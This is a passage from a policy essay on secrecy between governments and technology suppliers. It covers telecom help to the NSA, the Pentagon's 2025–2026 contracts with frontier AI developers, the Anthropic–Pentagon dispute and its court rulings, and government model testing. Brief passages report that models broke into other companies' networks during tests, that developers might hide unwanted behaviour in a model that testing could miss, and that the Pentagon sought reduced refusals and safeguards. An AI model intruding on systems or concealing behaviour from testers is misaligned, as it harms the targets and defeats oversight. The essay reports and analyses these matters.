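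The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2007 report on the immunity bill describes regular letters to the telephone companies stating that the president had authorised the programme and that the attorney general had found it lawful. One letter cited the White House counsel's opinion instead of the attorney general's. The fourth ground in section 802 closely matches these letters because it does not specify who must have decided that the activity was lawful. The executive branch could thus ask for help, approve its own request and later certify that its approval had been enough.

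The Senate committee also argued for immunity on the grounds that intelligence agencies depend on private companies. It warned that companies facing years of litigation "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future". It also thought the existing position was unfair, because a company could not use a valid certificate in court while the government claimed the certificate was secret.

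The unfairness was real, but blanket immunity was not the only remedy. Walker had already proposed to examine any certificate partly in private, which would have protected a company that had one. The warning about future cooperation is harder to dismiss, but it applies most clearly to lawful requests, and the law already protected companies that acted on those. Section 802 added protection for companies that had relied on the president's word alone.

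Qwest, a smaller carrier, refused to give the government its customers' phone records, according to a 2006 statement from the lawyer of its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio. The lawyer said that when the government asked for the records in the autumn of 2001, Nacchio asked whether it had a warrant or other legal process. He refused after learning that it had none and did not want to seek any, even from the secret surveillance court. The requests continued until he left in June 2002. Nacchio was facing insider trading charges when his lawyer gave this account, but it suggests that a company could see the legal problem at the time. His refusal protected Qwest's customers, but the public did not learn of it until more than four years later, after USA Today had reported the programme.

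### After the Snowden disclosures

Publicity had started to change what companies wanted well before 2013. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked, one company became uneasy about supplying phone records after the New York Times story of December 2005 and wanted a court order compelling it to do so. The surveillance court issued its first order for bulk phone records in May 2006, and the programme continued in secret, now supervised by judges.

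NSA slides that Snowden leaked in June 2013 named Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and others as sources of data, and early reports suggested that the agency had direct access to their servers. The companies denied this but could not publish the number of government demands they received, even though doing so might have reassured customers. Government secrecy had helped AT&T in court, but it was now costing the internet companies business. In the repeated-game model, they had much more to gain from disclosure than before.

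Google and Microsoft asked the surveillance court that June for permission to publish totals, and Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn made similar requests by September. *Presidential Intelligence* (Rascoff 2016) counts technology firms among those who also pressed the president on surveillance policy. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed that companies could report national security demands in bands of 1,000, or of 250 if they combined different kinds. Verizon and AT&T published their first transparency reports early that year, and Congress wrote similar options into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Twitter sued to publish more exact figures and lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2023.

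These reports would have revealed little about the programme of 2001. They count legal demands, so they leave out help that a company gives voluntarily. A single demand can also be very broad. The first order Snowden leaked required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls for about three months.

### How far the case applies to AI

An AI developer that supplies a secret programme may depend on the government's assurances as much as the telephone companies did. If the developer cannot see how an agency uses its model, it cannot easily judge whether the use is lawful. If someone sues the developer, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, and Congress could again grant immunity on the grounds that the country needs its help. Klein had no access to the secret room, but he could see the wiring outside it. A developer's uncleared staff may likewise notice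 an unusual version of a model or a request to remove a safeguard.

Lawsuits are likely to play a smaller part with AI developers than they did with telephone companies. AT&T's customers knew they were customers, and statutes gave them a right to sue carriers that disclosed their communications. A person whom an AI system wrongly flags as a threat may never learn that a model was involved, and may have no comparable claim against its developer. But the Pentagon buys AI through written contracts, which leave records that people can at least request under FOIA.

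The dispute over Room 641A was mainly about whether the surveillance was legal, not whether the equipment was safe. Secrecy about a frontier model may also hide a failed safety test or a dangerous capability, which would matter even if every use of the model were lawful. Counts of government demands would not reveal such facts. A developer's report would be more useful if it listed the agencies that use its models, the versions they use and the safeguards that differ from those in the public product.

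## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies

After 2001 the telephone companies helped the NSA largely on the basis of letters that the public could not see, whereas the Pentagon's dealings with AI developers rest on written agreements, some of which are now partly public. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. CDAO (2025) listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems among the intended areas of use, but Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that it did not specify which missions the work would support.

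The Pentagon has committed far less to OpenAI than the ceiling, which is the most it could spend. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a page of procurement data, dates OpenAI's award to June 2025 and puts the initial commitment at $1,999,998. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had raised the agreement's value by one dollar and extended it by a year, to June 2027.

OpenAI and the Pentagon also described the work differently. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote about better health care for service members, easier access to acquisition data and cyber defence. In its notice for the same agreement, the Pentagon referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains".

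Neither the Pentagon nor the companies explained how the models had been checked. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that an official answered questions about vetting with a statement on "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that it tests its models rigorously, but gave no details of any tests with or for the Pentagon. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI office, thought the official had missed an easy opportunity. He said that in that job he had kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public an account of testing.

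### What an "other transaction" is

The Pentagon made these awards as "other transactions", a legal form separate from standard procurement contracts and grants. Most procurement rules do not apply to them, which helps the Pentagon deal with companies outside the traditional defence industry. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines a prototype broadly enough to include a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A company can therefore qualify by adapting a chatbot it already sells.

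The Pentagon must give the congressional defence committees 30 days' advance notice of these agreements only if they are expected to cost more than $500 million. For a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, a senior contracting official must state in writing that the arrangement is essential to the project's success. The four AI agreements could together cost $800 million, but each falls below the $500 million threshold.

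Once a company completes a prototype under an agreement it won in competition, the Pentagon can award it the production work without a new competition. The Pentagon must notify congressional committees if that work will cost more than $100 million. OpenAI seems to have moved onto classified networks through an amendment to its prototype agreement, which would not by itself trigger this notice.

If an agreement provides for payments above $5 million, the law usually lets the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examine the participating companies' records, which FOIA does not cover. This right does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement with audit access in the previous year, and the Pentagon can waive it by explaining its reasons to Congress beforehand. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement passes the threshold, since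 the ceiling is $200 million but the recorded award is $2 million.

### Which records the statute protects

The signed agreements have no special protection from FOIA. Under the U.S. Code's *Research projects* section, which provides the underlying authority for other transactions, the Pentagon can withhold three kinds of record for five years after receiving them:

- a proposal, with its abstract and supporting documents
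- a business plan submitted in confidence
- technical information submitted in confidence

The protection applies only to material that the company submitted in a process that could lead to an award. It does not cover the agreement itself or its amendments, and it probably does not cover a report delivered after signing unless the report supports a bid for further work. Protection for a proposal that the Pentagon received in June 2025 would end in June 2030.

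The rule for ordinary contracts stops protecting a proposal once it becomes part of the contract. The rule for other transactions has no such exception, so the Pentagon may be able to withhold passages that it copied from a proposal into an agreement. To redact anything else, it needs one of FOIA's other exemptions, such as those for classified information and confidential business information.

It can be harder to find out that an agreement exists than to request a copy. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website. Another database used to be the main public source for them, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting its website to a system that requires a login. The database's data feed still worked when Poulson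 wrote. A 2021 law requires the Pentagon to set up procedures for listing individual agreements in a public database, but the Pentagon may leave out any whose disclosure it considers inappropriate on national security grounds.

### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

The Intercept sued for the contracts under FOIA, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and reported the results on September 8, 2026. The roughly 400 pages cover the four original agreements and some later amendments. They show a closer relationship between the Pentagon and the companies than the announcements suggested.

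All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. Besides the briefings on missions and threats, the Pentagon may give the companies its plans for adopting AI and datasets for testing models on military tasks. The companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Engineers and policy experts from each company also take part in tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

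The companies are therefore advising the Pentagon on how to adopt products they sell to it. This may be sensible, since few officials know the models as well as their makers do, but it gives outsiders a reason to want to see the advice. Much of that advice will be hard to obtain because some of the briefings take place in classified settings.

The Pentagon redacted later deliverables on both military and commercial grounds. This would be mutual shielding if the Pentagon cited a company's confidentiality to hide what the military had ordered, and parallel secrecy otherwise. A judge could find out which it was by making the Pentagon justify each redaction separately.

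### OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, shortly after Anthropic refused to accept one without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed".

The amendment that The Intercept obtained has the same date. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government completely redacted the section headed "System Oversight". Readers cannot tell from the heading whether OpenAI, the Pentagon or someone else oversees the system, or what happens when they find a problem.

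None of the released documents about Google and xAI has such a section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce their contracts for classified networks. The terms could be in those contracts or under another heading.

OpenAI had already published some of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which appeared the day after the deal and uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It set out three "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Publishing any operative wording from a classified-network contract within a day is unusually open. The excerpts are also more informative about permitted uses than anything The Intercept reports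 finding in the released documents. But OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and some of its claims go further than those passages.

| OpenAI's claim | Contract wording it published | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not direct autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | When the Pentagon considers human control necessary |
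| The model will not carry out mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and, after a March addition, no intentional domestic surveillance | How officials interpret "unconstrained" and "intentionally" |
| Later changes in law or policy will not loosen the limits | References to several laws, and to one weapons directive by its date | Whether another clause fixes the rules as they stood in 2026 |
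| OpenAI controls the safeguards and can verify compliance | None | What the safeguards detect and who learns of a violation |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement | None | Which military units count as intelligence agencies |

The weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and the next sentence of the contract sets testing requirements for AI in autonomous systems, which implies that the military may use such systems. OpenAI answers that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This technical point is reasonable for weapons that lose contact with their operators, but it is less relevant to a cloud model that recommends targets to a human commander.

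OpenAI's claim about future changes in the law is also hard to confirm. The published text gives a date for the weapons directive, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy", which would normally mean whatever is in force at the time.

The terms changed within days in response to criticism. The original text covered only "private information", so it did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios. On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording that covered "commercially acquired" data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had not yet formally signed it. An amendment dated February 27 cannot be used to confirm the new wording because it predates the March agreement. When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI in March for specific contract language, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's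 public statements.

Poulson found that when OpenAI made its promise about intelligence agencies, it had a separate $3.5 million agreement to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. The agreement does not break the promise, because Cyber Command is not formally an intelligence agency. But Paul Nakasone, the general who used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that OpenAI was avoiding this kind of work.

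The claims that matter most for safety have no published contract wording. OpenAI says that it runs the safeguards itself, updates the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It also says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI's cleared staff may know how well these measures work, but the law could forbid them to describe what they see. The public would probably learn of a violation only if OpenAI cancelled the contract and the government let it explain why, or if someone leaked the information.

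### The disputed "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. Two of the documents released to The Intercept indicate that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon may have had a harmless reason, since a model that will not discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. Or it may have wanted to remove safeguards against unlawful or dangerous uses. Heavy redactions around the phrase make it hard to tell which.

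OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contains the phrase. OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document, a contract version numbered P00003, appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

Several facts cast doubt on this account. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received bore a draft marking. Another document, which both parties signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted version P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

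None of this proves that the denial is false. Drafts often carry the same version number as the final text, so the February 6 signatures could belong to a corrected P00003. The lawyer's reversal would make sense whether OpenAI had spotted a genuine mistake or the partners had agreed on a story. An unredacted copy of the executed clause would settle the matter. Until one appears, the only evidence that the signed contract lacks the phrase is the word of the two parties that signed it, one of which first said the opposite.

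### Companies that forecast their own risks

Under the agreements, the companies also provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers that their next models may pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers have advanced forecasting methods and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She told The Intercept that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A forecast of an arms race gives a government a reason to buy more AI. Khlaaf also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models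 had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such developers should help design the military's safeguards.

Her alternative is independent assessment, which she told DefenseScoop has long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She doubted that the Pentagon had done enough of it before the 2025 awards. She said that risk assessments usually take longer than these awards seemed to allow, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She worried even though the projects were only experiments, because an outsider might extract secret data from a model the military had trained on it.

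The government still has good reason to use the companies' knowledge. A developer can study a model months before anyone else has access to it, and it sees failures during training that no outside tester could observe. The break-ins that Khlaaf cites became public because the developers disclosed them. Shanahan proposes that the companies share their internal test results and that the government also run its own tests. He added that the government could do much more if it had the model weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them, and the risk of theft is a good reason for caution, so government testers may have to work through access that the company controls.

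Khlaaf's objection is strongest when a company's forecast is used in place of a test. If a company warns that its next model may be able to attack power grids, officials lose little by taking the warning seriously, even if the company exaggerates. But if it predicts that the model will be safe to use in targeting, someone else should check. Secrecy makes checking harder because the forecasts go to a customer that may be eager to deploy the model, and both partners could have reasons to keep them from critics. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by letting security-cleared experts with no stake in the contracts compare past forecasts with what happened.

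### More companies on classified networks

The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists the seven companies that had signed agreements for classified systems by early May 2026: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The last four did not win prototype awards in 2025. According to the Examiner, Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI tool permitted in classified settings before these agreements.

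With seven suppliers to choose from, the Pentagon can more credibly threaten to drop one that speaks out, which makes silence more likely in the repeated-game model. The new deals may also spread responsibility across companies. If one company's model runs on another's cloud, the first may control the safeguards while the second holds the records of use, so an investigator would need information from both companies.

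Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts, rather than laws and regulations, are increasingly setting the rules for military AI. She doubts that this "regulation by contract" is well suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Unlike a published statute, a contract is public only as far as the parties or a court allow. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. The other companies' contracts for classified networks were still unreleased in September 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether the Pentagon had done so or whether any of those companies had accepted.

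## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The public knows more about the terms Anthropic refused than about the terms most of its rivals accepted, because Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in the press and then in court. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts before ruling against the government on most points.

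### From negotiation to designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called Anthropic the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Military users had looser rules than commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

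The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. The deal that finally failed was for classified networks, according to The Intercept. The break came quickly in early 2026:

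- **January 9.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.
- **February 24.** Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the wording. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
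- **February 26.** Amodei refused in public. A spokesperson said that the Pentagon's latest draft came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).
- **February 27.** At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
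- **March 3.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, which Anthropic learned of the next day.
- **March 4.** Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations and had just written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a revised draft and said "we are very close here".

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. The designation was also unusual. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the two laws that allow it.

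### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic control. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set legal limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already prohibits the worst uses, and a supplier should not add its own restrictions.

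The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander has little time to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. The government's lawyer later warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

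Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right to refuse to sell Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The reliability argument is stronger, because a developer knows its model's failures better than its customers do. Whether surveillance law is strict enough is a political question, on which a company has no special authority.

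Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. The lawsuits were therefore mostly about what the government may do to a company that turns it down.

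Pentagon lawyers would have decided in private what counted as "lawful" under one side's wording, or as "mass surveillance" under the other's. The public would not have seen how officials applied either version.

### What the quarrel made public

The law that Hegseth cited in his letter to Anthropic lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation. In the California case, however, the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. Anthropic submitted sworn statements about how its military product works, which a FOIA request could not have produced. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained came from a separate lawsuit, not from this dispute.

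| Subject | What the dispute made public | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Three months of emails between Amodei and Michael, in which they traded draft contract wording | Most of what they said in meetings |
| Safeguards | The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk but cannot block them | The scores, and what officials do with them |
| Testing | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it | The results |
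| Failures | In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Any comparable problems on classified systems |
| Operations | An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in one operation | What Claude did in that operation |
| Reasons for the designation | Michael's four-page memo | Which milder measures the Pentagon considered, if any |

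The Information published a leaked internal memo in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's replacement deal "safety theater". Most of what the public knows about how the military used Claude also comes from leaks. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The court papers show how Anthropic delivered Claude and on what terms, but almost nothing about what soldiers did with it.

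### What a supplier can see on a classified network

On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he did not know, The Intercept reported.

According to Anthropic's sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut, the company gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, which runs it on systems Anthropic cannot enter. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, see the risk scores, change the model or switch it off. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and approves before use. The two limits on use were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

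Anthropic gets what it does know about the use of its technology from officials, who send feedback and report problems, and from conversations with contractors. But asking questions turned out to be risky. In his memo, Michael criticized Anthropic because its leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that he meant the executive's remark to the contractor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. If officials treat a question as a sign of hostility, a supplier has good reason not to ask, and can then truthfully say that it doesn't know how its technology is used.

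This lack of access weakens both sides' positions. Michael at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but the government dropped that claim once it was clear that the company could not. Anthropic was fighting for limits, but it would probably learn of a violation only through a leak. The limits could still have mattered inside the Pentagon, because they would have given military lawyers or a whistleblower a definite rule to cite.

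Other suppliers may see more of how their models are used than Anthropic could. If OpenAI runs its own safeguards on classified networks, as it says it does, its cleared staff could notice misuse that Anthropic's staff could not.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

The California case concerned the government's action under section 3252 of the military procurement code, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26. On August 27, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

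Lin also held that the designation violated the law it relied on. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. She read this as applying to covert acts, not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered, but Hegseth's six identical letters omitted this information.

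The government won on some issues. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against Anthropic. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Anthropic filed the other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department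 of War*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges differed partly over how much the opacity of AI should count against a supplier. By the summer, the government's main worry was that Anthropic could hide unwanted behaviour in a future model before delivering it. At the May hearing, Katsas suggested that this concern remained even if the company had no off switch, because "the model is unpredictable". Lin answered that other companies' models are just as opaque, as the government conceded, and that the Pentagon tests each version. The worry is reasonable,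 because testing can miss deliberately hidden behaviour, but it applies to every frontier developer. The only factor the government cited that distinguished Anthropic was a loss of trust.

The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin's decision protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with it, while the D.C. Circuit's lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would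 probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### The move away from Claude, and the NSA's use of Mythos

The Pentagon went ahead with removing Anthropic's products without waiting for the appeal. In early March it had given its components 180 days to do so. On September 10, about a week after that period ended, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that soldiers on the Maven targeting system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check his claim because neither the tests nor the tasks are public. His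 argument that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model is more convincing.

Other parts of the government were moving towards Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei met White House officials to discuss it on April 17, and at about that time news reports cited by Lin indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, whose designation of Anthropic the D.C. Circuit had just left in force. The phase-out period might explain why an agency kept an older version of Claude for a few months, but it does not obviously explain why it would adopt a new model.

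The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. It may have judged that the benefit of finding software flaws outweighed the danger, or that defensive work was safer than targeting. Lin took the collaboration as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The reports date from the spring, so they do not show whether the NSA was still using Mythos after the September ruling.

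### Did the end of the relationship break the silence?

The repeated-game model predicts that partners will start to disclose when they expect their relationship to end, because they have less to lose. The dispute broadly fits this prediction. Anthropic had worked under its two limits for about two years without a public fight with the Pentagon. Both sides then made public accusations within days of the deadline, and the most detailed disclosures followed in the lawsuits.

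The timing does not fit the model perfectly. In January and February, when both sides still hoped for a deal, news reports based on anonymous sources described the negotiations. Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations. If he was right, the company spoke out partly to get better terms, a motive the model does not include. Much of the later disclosure resulted from litigation, because the government had to produce a record to defend its decision.

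The model does better at predicting what stayed secret. A company that breaks with a customer is still not free to reveal classified facts, and the operational details remained hidden. Anthropic also still had some reason to be discreet, because it was working with other parts of the government. In September it gave The Intercept no comment on its Pentagon contract.

The case made a public dispute with the government look more expensive to other companies. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The estimate comes from a company seeking relief in court, and the Justice Department later interpreted the designation more narrowly, telling Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated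 to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Even so, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The lesson other companies draw from the case depends on what they think the government punished. The government told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Companies that believe this will see nothing to gain from keeping their objections private. But Lin concluded that the real offence was the public criticism, and a company that agrees with her has a strong reason to settle disagreements with the Pentagon in secret.

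There is good evidence that people in the industry were afraid. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could chill professional debate about the technology. The evidence that companies became quieter is weaker. Hegseth said in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so they may have been quiet already. OpenAI published some of its contract wording the day after the designation was announced, partly because the dispute had drawn attention to its deal.

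By April 8, those who had filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included four technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity. None of Anthropic's main rivals had filed a brief in its own name, which suggests some caution. They may have feared the Pentagon or simply seen no reason to help a competitor.

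## Government test results in the United States and Britain

Government bodies that only test AI models have less reason to protect the developers than a customer like the Pentagon does. Two such bodies, CAISI in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, test models from the same American companies. In June 2026, American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In August, AISI published an account of two American models that had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests.

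### How voluntary testing works

In both countries, developers submit their models voluntarily. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, described the American arrangement in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers give CAISI access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Developers can then use the findings to improve their products. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI also tests models after release.

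The developer keeps the model, but a government normally owns the findings its staff produce. An agreement could still let the developer review a report before publication or block it. NIST's announcement summarised the agreements but did not reproduce them or state who may publish results, so readers cannot tell whether publication also requires the developers' consent.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The announcement did not list the changes. A spokesperson told reporters that the older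 partnerships were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

Later that month the Commerce Department removed its web page about the new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. News outlets had already quoted the announcement, so the removal hid little. A more serious gap is that outsiders do not know what counts as a good or bad result. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for, "not just who it's testing with".

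NIST also announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The figure seems to include tests done both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by company or country. CAISI has published only a handful of assessments of individual models, so most of the evaluations are probably still private.

### The instruction to stop publishing

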